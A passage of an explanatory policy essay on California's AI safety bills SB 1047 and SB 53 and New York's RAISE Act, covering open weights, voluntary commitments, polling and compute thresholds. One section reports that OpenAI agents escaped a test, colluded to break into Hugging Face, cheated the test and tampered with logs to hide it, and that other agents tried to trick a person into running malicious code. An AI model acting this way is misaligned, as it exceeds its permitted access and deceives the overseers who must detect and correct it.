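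Bengio, who described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source, gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make sexual images of children. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but the developer could do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

SB 1047 would not have prevented that case, because such images were not among the bill's critical harms and no open model had reached its computing threshold. The example still shows that terms of use can do little after a model is released, and Bengio was concerned about much more capable future models.

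A company that is unsure whether a model is safe should consider that release is permanent. If it delays the model for three months of testing and the model proves safe, the public has lost three months of access. If it releases the model immediately and the model proves dangerous, the danger remains for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Testing first is therefore sensible even when serious danger is unlikely, provided that the company can learn something useful from the tests. This argument supports delay and care, but not permanent secrecy. It is weaker when people can already download a similar model, because another release then adds little risk.

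### How much evidence should come first?

Lofgren doubted that companies could learn much from the tests. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that no standard evaluation could show with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill did not address. She cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being.

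The University of California letter also criticized the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, members of Congress called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, warned in a message attached to the veto letter that a duty of reasonable care could stop safety practices from improving. He argued that companies would be safest in court if they did what every other company did, so none would risk trying a better method.

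Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*. Its vice president for political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, pointed to the laboratories' testing promises to the White House, as Wiener had. The members had also said that developers would have to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that did not exist. Gandhi replied that the bill imposed no such requirement and that the institute had published guidance in July. Russell and colleagues expected the standard of care to rise as methods improved, which would give companies a reason to pay for better methods rather than cause the freeze Chilson predicted.

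Lofgren was right that testing was immature in 2024. But tests too crude to show that a model is dangerous can't show that it is safe either, and a mistaken release cannot be undone. The federal agency's advice was about the models of its day, whereas SB 1047 was aimed at larger ones. Monitoring can work only if the warning comes before the release. Closed models have often reached a new ability some months before open ones, so officials have a chance to notice a danger early, but only if someone tests the closed models and reports the results, as SB 1047 would have required.

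### The appeals of 2026

By 2026, large companies had taken up much of the argument. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, reported growing speculation that the Trump administration might restrict open models for national security and to counter the popularity of Chinese ones. The joint statement of 24 July was a response to that possibility.

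The statement's first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla, a16z and Y Combinator. OpenAI had joined by the next day, when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Google, Amazon and EleutherAI, according to Microsoft's page for the statement (2026), though Anthropic did not sign.

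The companies repeated the arguments about inspection and defence, but mentioned universities only in passing. They wrote mostly about economics: cheaper models for everyday tasks, more competition, and customers not tied to one supplier. They asked the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation, training one model on another's outputs.

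The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They wrote that the right response was "not to prohibit open weights". This does not settle the dispute over SB 1047, which would have let a developer publish a model after testing it and taking reasonable care. The signatories favoured rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", but did not say whether the law should require tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a maker can withdraw its product, but with published weights the rule would take effect only after copies had spread.

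According to Willison, Anthropic answered three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The debate was over what conditions a developer should have to meet, and neither side was openly asking for a general ban on open weights.

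In the same week, nearly 200 companies asked the administration not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. This request partly conflicts with the joint statement's emphasis on American leadership. China dominated open-weight AI, as Chow noted, so an American startup that wanted a cheap model to modify had good reason to choose a Chinese one. Cutting off access would have protected American developers from competition but hurt American users.

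The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models. It claimed that businesses across industries were benefiting from them, including through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Which rules would the critics accept?

Some critics oppose any duty attached to publishing a model. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor who signed the veto letter, told Newsom to "regulate use cases" and not to make people afraid to release open models. Amendments to a bill like SB 1047 would be unlikely to satisfy someone who holds this view.

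The AI Alliance also preferred rules on how AI is used, but it named terms on which it could accept the bill's structure. It wanted an exemption that responsible open developers could actually obtain, duties limited to what a developer controlled, and exceptions for developers who released models with adequate safeguards.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face went further and called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation". They asked Wiener to:

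- explain what "reasonable assurance" required;
- divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a model, according to what each can do about the risk;
- make the planned regulator update its thresholds regularly, in consultation with academics and open-source developers;
- widen the definition of an open-source model to include those released with legal or technical limits on their use.

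Critics of the bill compared it to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would type a ransom note with it. The comparison is fair for most uses of a language model, but it fits less well when a model supplies expertise that a criminal lacks and could not easily find elsewhere.

Lofgren supported CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and wanted the legislature to set the bill aside for further study. Li offered to help Wiener write a different law, though Marcus complained that she had made no concrete proposal for dealing with catastrophic risks.

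Wiener's amendments, including the reasonable care standard and the open-source seat on the Board of Frontier Models, met several of the narrower requests. Gandhi pointed out that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for the result. The AI Alliance still asked for a veto. Under the final text, the original developer had to consider the risks of cheaper alterations, but a developer cannot test every version that others might make.

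## The case for the bills

Supporters of SB 1047 based their case mainly on the promises the largest AI companies had already made to test their models. Wiener developed this argument in open letters in May, July and August 2024. Bengio, Hinton and other researchers gave reasons to doubt that the companies would keep these promises without a law.

### From promises to law

A company that releases a dangerous model early keeps the extra revenue, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company. Bankruptcy also limits what the company can lose. As an invented example, suppose a company worth $50 billion sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that its new model will help cause a pandemic costing $2 trillion. The expected cost to society is $2 billion, but the expected cost to the company is at most $50 million. If more testing would remove the danger but delay the release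 at a cost of $200 million, the tests would be worthwhile for society but not for the company's shareholders.

Competition makes it riskier to delay regulation. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) expected the pressure to move quickly, "potentially despite safety", to grow as investment increased. *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, who had told Vox that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours". In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

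The companies made their promises to the White House, starting in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The White House commitments included testing whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on safety. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect, which suggests they expected regulation.

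Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments on 30 yes-or-no measures, using what they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, with an average of 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the figures don't prove that companies broke their commitments. But the White House had set up no way to check compliance, and outsiders often could not tell whether a company had done what it promised.

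In his July letter to Y Combinator and a16z, Wiener warned that voluntary commitments could change when a company got new leaders or new competitors. Anthropic dropped one such commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety plan dating from 2023. The earlier version had committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic (2026) explained that the evidence of risk was ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

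The old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. Still, Wiener had predicted this kind of retreat, and it came from the large developer most sympathetic to his bill. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's own reasoning obliged it to push harder for regulation.

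A law can help because it binds competitors too. Bengio argued in his reply to Li that legal duties would "level the competitive playing field". If every developer must spend three months on tests, none loses customers to a rival that skips them. But a Californian law would mostly not reach Chinese rivals. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the Democrat Gary Peters said that this left policymakers "between a rock and a hard place" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). His colleague Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

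Wiener kept enforcement narrow by rejecting a licensing system, automatic liability for damage and lawsuits by members of the public. He reminded Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum" and objected that potentially catastrophic AI systems faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. Employees of leading AI companies also signed a statement calling tests for severe harms "feasible and appropriate", according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

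Bengio also wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework", but SB 1047 left much of the safety assessment to them, subject to the yearly audit. Unlike a voluntary promise, the bill let the attorney general sue over a careless assessment and protected employees who reported one. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the whistleblower protections in their long letters on the bill.

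To reassure industry, Wiener wrote that companies' existing testing would "substantially meet" his bill's requirements. This weakened his case in one respect, because if he was right, the bill would have changed little at first for the most careful laboratories. Its value lay in holding them to their practices later and bringing less careful developers up to the same standard. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former OpenAI employees, thought OpenAI's opposition to the bill cast doubt on the strength of the company's commitments.

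### A disaster would also hurt the industry

Wiener said that safety and innovation "complement one another". He argued that a major accident would damage trust in all AI products, and that the industry could lose its "license to experiment". He gave the example of Cruise, a self-driving car company that had to stop operating after a single collision. Bengio and Hinton made a similar point in their letter, writing that looser oversight of Boeing had been horrific for the public and the aircraft industry.

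A company that an accident would ruin already has a reason to be careful, so the argument for a law depends on the damage spreading to other companies. A careless developer could then cost its careful competitors their customers, and they could not prevent this by improving their own tests. Cruise's rival Waymo did not suffer this kind of damage, since it kept its driverless cars running in San Francisco and later expanded. But California regulators could suspend Cruise's permits and leave Waymo's alone, which may have helped passengers to go on trusting Waymo. No AI regulator in 2024 could have distinguished a careless laboratory from a careful one in a similar way.

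The aviation comparison has a different weakness. Airlines had established best practices, an industry lobbyist told Lovely, whereas AI was still changing rapidly. Lovely replied that AI companies urged caution only about regulation while racing to build more powerful systems.

### Was the danger real?

The strongest objection in 2024 was that nobody had shown the danger to be real. Lofgren called the dangers "hypothetical existential risks". Wiener conceded much of this objection in May, when he wrote that existing models could not cause the harms his bill addressed, the next generation probably could not either, and perhaps no model ever would.

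Wiener said the bill concerned "tangible risks" such as new pathogens and attacks on power grids or banks. He cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected AI models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. He also cited an expert who had tested a model intensively and said such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named help with weapons as a potential threat from their models. These were informed forecasts, but Wiener could not point to an attack that a model had made possible.

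Bengio and Hinton's letter argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies "should have no issue" with being accountable for them, but companies would still have to pay for auditors, lawyers and delays. Wiener argued more persuasively that a developer whose tests found nothing dangerous would have to do little beyond the testing. Lofgren complained that the bill ignored present harms, and Wiener replied that about 30 other AI bills, including ones on deepfakes and discrimination, were still before the legislature. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, compared the complaint to rejecting a wildfire bill because it ignored flooding, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024).

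In 2026, the evidence changed most for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an episode that Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, described at the September Senate hearing that Liu covered. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking abilities. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide them, partly by interfering with logs. OpenAI's staff did not notice the collusion for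 weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions, and in one case tried to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*).

The risk of AI systems attacking an outside organisation without being told to is therefore no longer hypothetical. Bengio and Hinton had warned about autonomous agents in their letter two years earlier. But the breach did far less damage than the critical harms covered by SB 1047 would. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety group Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots".

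The evidence on other dangers is more mixed. An AI system helped an attacker find the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and try thousands of password combinations, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests it could run for biological weapons risk, so it could no longer argue strongly that this risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.

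The incidents also exposed a limit of the bills. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of dangerous abilities, the kind of test that safety bills would require. An assessment due before release would have come too late to help, and a 72-hour reporting deadline does little until the company notices the incident. SB 1047's safeguards before and during training were more relevant. Hobbhahn told senators that researchers had no reliable way to monitor models whose reasoning people cannot read. Lofgren's doubts about the science of AI safety have therefore proved better founded than her doubts about the danger.

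### Disclosure, duties of care and bans

People who want legislation disagree about how far it should go. Some mainly want developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. The state would punish companies that lie or fail to disclose, but would leave most technical decisions to them. SB 53 took this approach. Senator Wiener's office said the bill would turn voluntary commitments into law and create a "level playing field".

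Others want enforceable duties of care, like those in SB 1047, under which a developer could break the law by publishing and following a poor plan. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired the September hearing, proposed a stricter rule, "if you break it, you pay for it", under which a developer would pay for damage even if it had been careful.

A third group wants to pause or ban the most advanced AI work. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

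The same people often support more than one approach. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig all backed SB 1047, and later praised another Californian bill as the "most responsive, well-designed model yet" in *The merits of SB 813*. The Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and later publicised favourable polling on SB 1047 in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

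Critics often answered one group of AI safety advocates with arguments that better fit another. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the tech industry coalition Chamber of Progress said that the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world". Wiener and two of the bill's sponsors told Lovely that they were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction, so the criticism might better fit someone who wants to ban AI for fear of extinction. After Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations and better monitoring, neither of which requires a pause, Senator Joni Ernst objected at the 2026 hearing that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause".

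Supporters were partly responsible for the confusion. When prominent scientists call a bill the "bare minimum" and a "first step", its opponents can reasonably ask what further measures will follow.

### What the polls measured

Both sides commissioned polls on SB 1047, and the results depended heavily on the wording. The table compares three polls of California voters from 2024.

| Date | Who ran or commissioned it | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
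|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation | The bill requires safety tests and creates liability for catastrophes if developers took no proper precautions; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill | A new state agency decides how developers may build AI; small startups risk fines of tens of millions; companies may leave | 28% | 46% |
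| 13–14 September | AIPI, with wording agreed with the sceptic Dean Ball | The bill requires safety protocols, audits and certification, and sets up a state board; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the wording used in July, which made the bill easy to like because few people would excuse a company that caused a catastrophe after neglecting precautions.

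The Chamber's question was much worse. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) shows that respondents first read that AI could bring the state up to 11 million jobs, and then that the bill would make "small startup companies" liable for fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". The question gave no argument for the bill and did not mention the $100 million threshold. It was at least accurate about the new agency, because Wiener did not remove the Frontier Model Division from the bill until three days after the polling ended. The American Prospect reported that a Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill was surprised that the question had produced "only" 46 percent opposition.

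The September poll deserves the most weight because an advocate and a critic of regulation wrote it together. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported majority support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. The lead shrank when respondents learned who stood on each side, with 48 percent agreeing with the supporters and 33 percent with the opponents. When asked which worried them more, 54 percent chose malicious use of AI and 31 percent chose the concentration of power in large companies and closed models.

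SB 1047's sponsors reported the largest majorities in favor of it. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm found 77 percent support in California in May 2024. In September, 80 percent of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Pew Research Center, which had no stake in the bill, asked about regulation more broadly. Of Americans familiar with chatbots, 67 percent worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far, KQED reported.

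Later polls also found support for regulation. In 2025, 73 percent of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, according to *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. Massachusetts respondents generally supported reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours and penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to WGBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026).

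The swing from 28 to 80 percent suggests that most respondents had no settled opinion of SB 1047 and reacted to the description they were given. A clear majority supported the bill when it was described fairly. But the bill would not necessarily have changed many votes, and AIPI itself acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues.

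## Which developers the bills would cover

Opponents of SB 1047 said it would burden startups, and Wiener said it did not apply to them at all. Under the final text, Wiener was right about nearly all startups. A company had duties as a developer only if it used more than $100 million worth of computing to train one model, or more than $10 million worth to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. Some startups can spend that much, and the bill made no exception for them.

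### How SB 1047's tests changed

Wiener's early drafts covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model that its developer could expect to perform about as well as a 10^26 FLOP model would have in 2024, however little computing it took. On 5 June 2024, two weeks after the Senate vote, Wiener removed the performance clause and added the $100 million test, so a model now had to exceed both thresholds. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, which favoured a stronger bill, called this the big change. According to Brookings, the reason was that computing gets cheaper, so smaller companies would eventually have been able to afford 10^26 FLOP.

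Under the text of 16 May, a company could fine-tune someone else's model indefinitely without becoming responsible for it, which Brookings considered one of the bill's real problems. By July, the bill treated a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 FLOP as a new covered model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A model fine-tuned with less compute still counted as a derivative of the original, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Wiener added the $10 million test for fine-tuning on 15 August.

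| Version of SB 1047 | Training a new model | Fine-tuning a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2024 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or similar expected performance | No amount made the fine-tuner responsible |
| July 2024 | More than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | At least 3×10^25 FLOP |
| Final text | More than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | At least 3×10^25 FLOP and over $10 million |

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also specified how to measure cost. Only computing counted, not salaries or data. Developers had to price it at the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, even if they owned their chips or received the computing as a gift. The dollar amounts would have risen with inflation from 2026.

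The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that from January 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar ones. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes a further protection for people who fine-tuned open-weight models. Only their own computing would count towards the threshold, because they often cannot tell how much fine-tuning a model received before its release.

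CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 would have placed obligations on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers. Under SB 1047, a startup that rented out a large enough computing cluster would have had to check its customers, even if it trained no models itself.

### Did the bill reach startups?

In its August letter, a16z called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI startups, including several in its own portfolio, had raised more than that for training. The threshold applied to spending on computing for a single model rather than to funds raised, so a startup that raised $150 million and trained two models with $60 million of computing each would have had no covered model. The letter also counted data as a training cost, but the bill did not.

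Wiener's claim that startups were exempt was a prediction that they could not afford enough computing to be covered. The bill did not exempt companies for being new, small or unprofitable.

The firm's claim about modified models mattered more, because far more businesses modify large models than train them. a16z correctly noted that the definition of a derivative had no minimum for many kinds of modification, but this did not support its conclusion that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill imposed its safety duties on developers, defined as those who did the initial training of a covered model or enough fine-tuning to create a new one. Someone who connected a covered model to a customer database had made a derivative, but was not its developer and had no duty to test it.

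Brookings found that a16z had misconstrued the definition of "developer" when it wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". That criticism is fair about derivatives but a little harsh about the quoted claim, because when a16z sent its letter on 2 August, the fine-tuning test had a compute threshold but no cost threshold.

However, the compute threshold already exempted much the same developers. Wiener's office had estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost over $100 million, or at least $1 for every 10^18 FLOP. At that price, 3×10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning would cost at least $30 million. The $10 million test that Wiener added two weeks later therefore exempted nobody else at 2024 prices. It would have begun to exempt more developers once computing was about three times cheaper.

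Y Combinator made the broadest claim about coverage. It wrote that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", and gave Google's search algorithm as a possible example. Wiener correctly replied that the two thresholds ruled this out.

### Growth in training compute

a16z also argued that the thresholds would catch more companies every year. It cited an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. It predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year, and counted three existing models above 3×10^25 FLOP: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4.

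That count used the wrong threshold. The 3×10^25 FLOP threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three companies had trained these models from scratch, so the 10^26 FLOP threshold applied. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached it.

Suppose a company's largest training run uses 3×10^25 FLOP, and the compute used for its largest runs grows 4.1-fold a year. Reaching 10^26 FLOP requires 3.33-fold growth, which takes ln(3.33) / ln(4.1) ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months.

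The company's training run must also meet the $100 million cost threshold. Suppose computing costs $1 per 10^18 FLOP at the start, so the first run costs $30 million, and the price falls by a third each year (an invented rate). After ten months, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $71 million, so the bill would not yet cover it. The company would reach $100 million after about fourteen months, with a run of 1.6×10^26 FLOP.

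In this example, the cost test delays coverage by only four months. But the company has also more than tripled its spending per run in little over a year, which few startups can do. Epoch estimated the growth of training compute, not of startup budgets. A company that kept spending $30 million per run would never have had duties under the bill, however much compute that money bought.

a16z went on to invoke Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It compared SB 1047 to export controls of the 1990s on "supercomputers", which would now apply to smartphones. The comparison suits a law that measures only computing power, as the bill did until June 2024. Under the later text, cheaper chips would have taken models out of the bill's scope, because 10^26 FLOP would eventually cost less than $100 million.

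a16z had a better point about the planned Frontier Model Division, which could have changed the definition of a covered model after January 2027. The firm saw no guarantee that the definition would continue to exclude startups. The final text provided that guarantee because no agency could lower the dollar thresholds.

### Three developers under SB 1047

A startup that spends $2 million to fine-tune a released model on medical records is not a developer under the bill and has no safety duties. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, it uses 2×10^24 FLOP, a fifteenth of the compute threshold for fine-tuning, and it spends a fifth of the cost threshold. Read literally, the final text might not have made the startup's model a derivative, because it listed fine-tuned copies only where the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That was probably a drafting mistake, and it doesn't change the startup's duties.

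A university group that trains a model from scratch with $3 million of computing is far below both thresholds. But the bill had no exemption for academic research, so a private university that obtained $100 million of donated computing for one model could have become a developer. A public university might not have been covered even then, because the duties applied to a "person", which the bill defined as an individual, various kinds of company and association, or "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of California is a state institution, although a court might have decided that its governing corporation still counted as a person.

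A company that spends $120 million on one training run may or may not be covered. If all the money goes on computing at $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the company uses 1.2×10^26 FLOP and has all the duties of a developer, even if it is two years old and has no customers. If $30 million pays for staff and data, the computing costs only $90 million and the company has no duties. It also has none if the market price is $1.50 per 10^18 FLOP, because $120 million then buys only 8×10^25 FLOP.

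### Revenue tests in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In SB 53, Wiener kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but replaced the cost test with a revenue test. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. According to the California Department of Technology, the stricter duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates also had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding these duties by training its models in a subsidiary.

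In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue test, initially $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September, Wiener had raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis. He had also removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered. The Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year and makes recommendations, but changing the definitions requires another law.

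The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. The amendments that Governor Hochul negotiated when she signed the act replaced this threshold with a $500 million revenue test like California's.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Startup that fine-tunes a released model for $2 million | No developer duties | No developer duties |
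| University group that trains a $3 million model | No developer duties | No developer duties |
| Startup with no revenue that trains a model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP for $120 million | All developer duties | Not a large frontier developer |
| Company with $600 million in revenue and the same training run | All developer duties | Large frontier developer |

The revenue test largely answers a16z's argument about fixed costs, because a company with $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers and auditors. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory that raised $2 billion from investors and trained the most capable model in the world, but sold nothing, would not count as a large frontier developer. In the findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks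 in future.

The free-market Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised the combination of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue as "clear and narrow" but said the definition of a frontier model needed improvement.

### Frontier models below the threshold

Lawyers expected SB 53 to cover more models as computing power grew. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of "scope creep" for this reason, much as a16z had warned Wiener a year earlier. By late 2026, the law's scope had instead become too narrow.

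On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The count included the training that follows pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that many recent gains in ability had come from better algorithms and not only from more computing power, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

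If training runs had grown 4.1-fold a year since a16z's letter, the equivalent of a 3×10^25 FLOP run in August 2024 would have taken about 8×10^26 FLOP by December 2026. Most Claude models from 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, about an eighth of that. But Anthropic is only one company, and its largest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If any did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, though its models below that threshold are not frontier models.

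Anthropic had ample computing power. Josh You of Epoch AI put its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 1 percent of that quarter's spending. The size of a single run has become a poor measure of a developer's resources as well as of its models' abilities.

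Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to IT之家, McCandlish attributed this gap to reliance on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone.

SB 1047 had the same threshold, so it would not have covered such a model either. Even if the state agency had lowered the compute threshold in 2027, the bill would still have excluded these models because of its $100 million cost test, which Wiener added to protect startups. A run of less than 10^26 FLOP costs less than that unless computing has become more expensive since 2024.

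### Is a compute threshold arbitrary?

Opponents of SB 1047 called its thresholds arbitrary for different reasons. a16z expected them to cover more and more small companies, while Y Combinator argued that computing power might not reflect the capabilities or dangers of future models. Evidence from 2026 counts against a16z's prediction, at least for Anthropic's models, and supports Y Combinator's doubt.

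In July 2024, Wiener gave a reasonable defence of the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI. He said that, on the evidence then available, models below it could not cause critical harm, because people had already tested such models for dangerous abilities. But a developer in 2026 can get a much more capable model from the same amount of computing, so tests of 2024 models no longer show that the threshold is safe.

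The performance clause that Wiener removed in June 2024 was meant to address this situation by covering any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, even if better algorithms had made it much cheaper to train. It would also have justified a16z's fears. If better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance by two-thirds each year (another invented rate), then after two years a developer could match the 2024 model with about 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which would cost $11 million even at 2024 prices. Many startups could afford that. Legislators must eventually either cover small companies or leave some dangerous models uncovered.

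Compute has a practical advantage over performance as a threshold, because a developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts but cannot test the model's performance until the model exists. This mattered for SB 1047 because several of its duties began before training.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories use it when setting common limits on development. But developers can only forecast a model's loss before training it, and Kaplan noted that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

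Anthropic wants to keep a compute threshold but lower it. When it supported SB 53, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

At 2024 prices, 10^25 FLOP of compute would cost about $10 million, so Sacks's warning that Anthropic's draft bill would reach most of Silicon Valley would be plausible if compute were the law's only test. A revenue test would keep the lower threshold from burdening startups, but it would also exempt any startup that trained a dangerous model. Legislators would have to lower the compute threshold again as algorithms improved.

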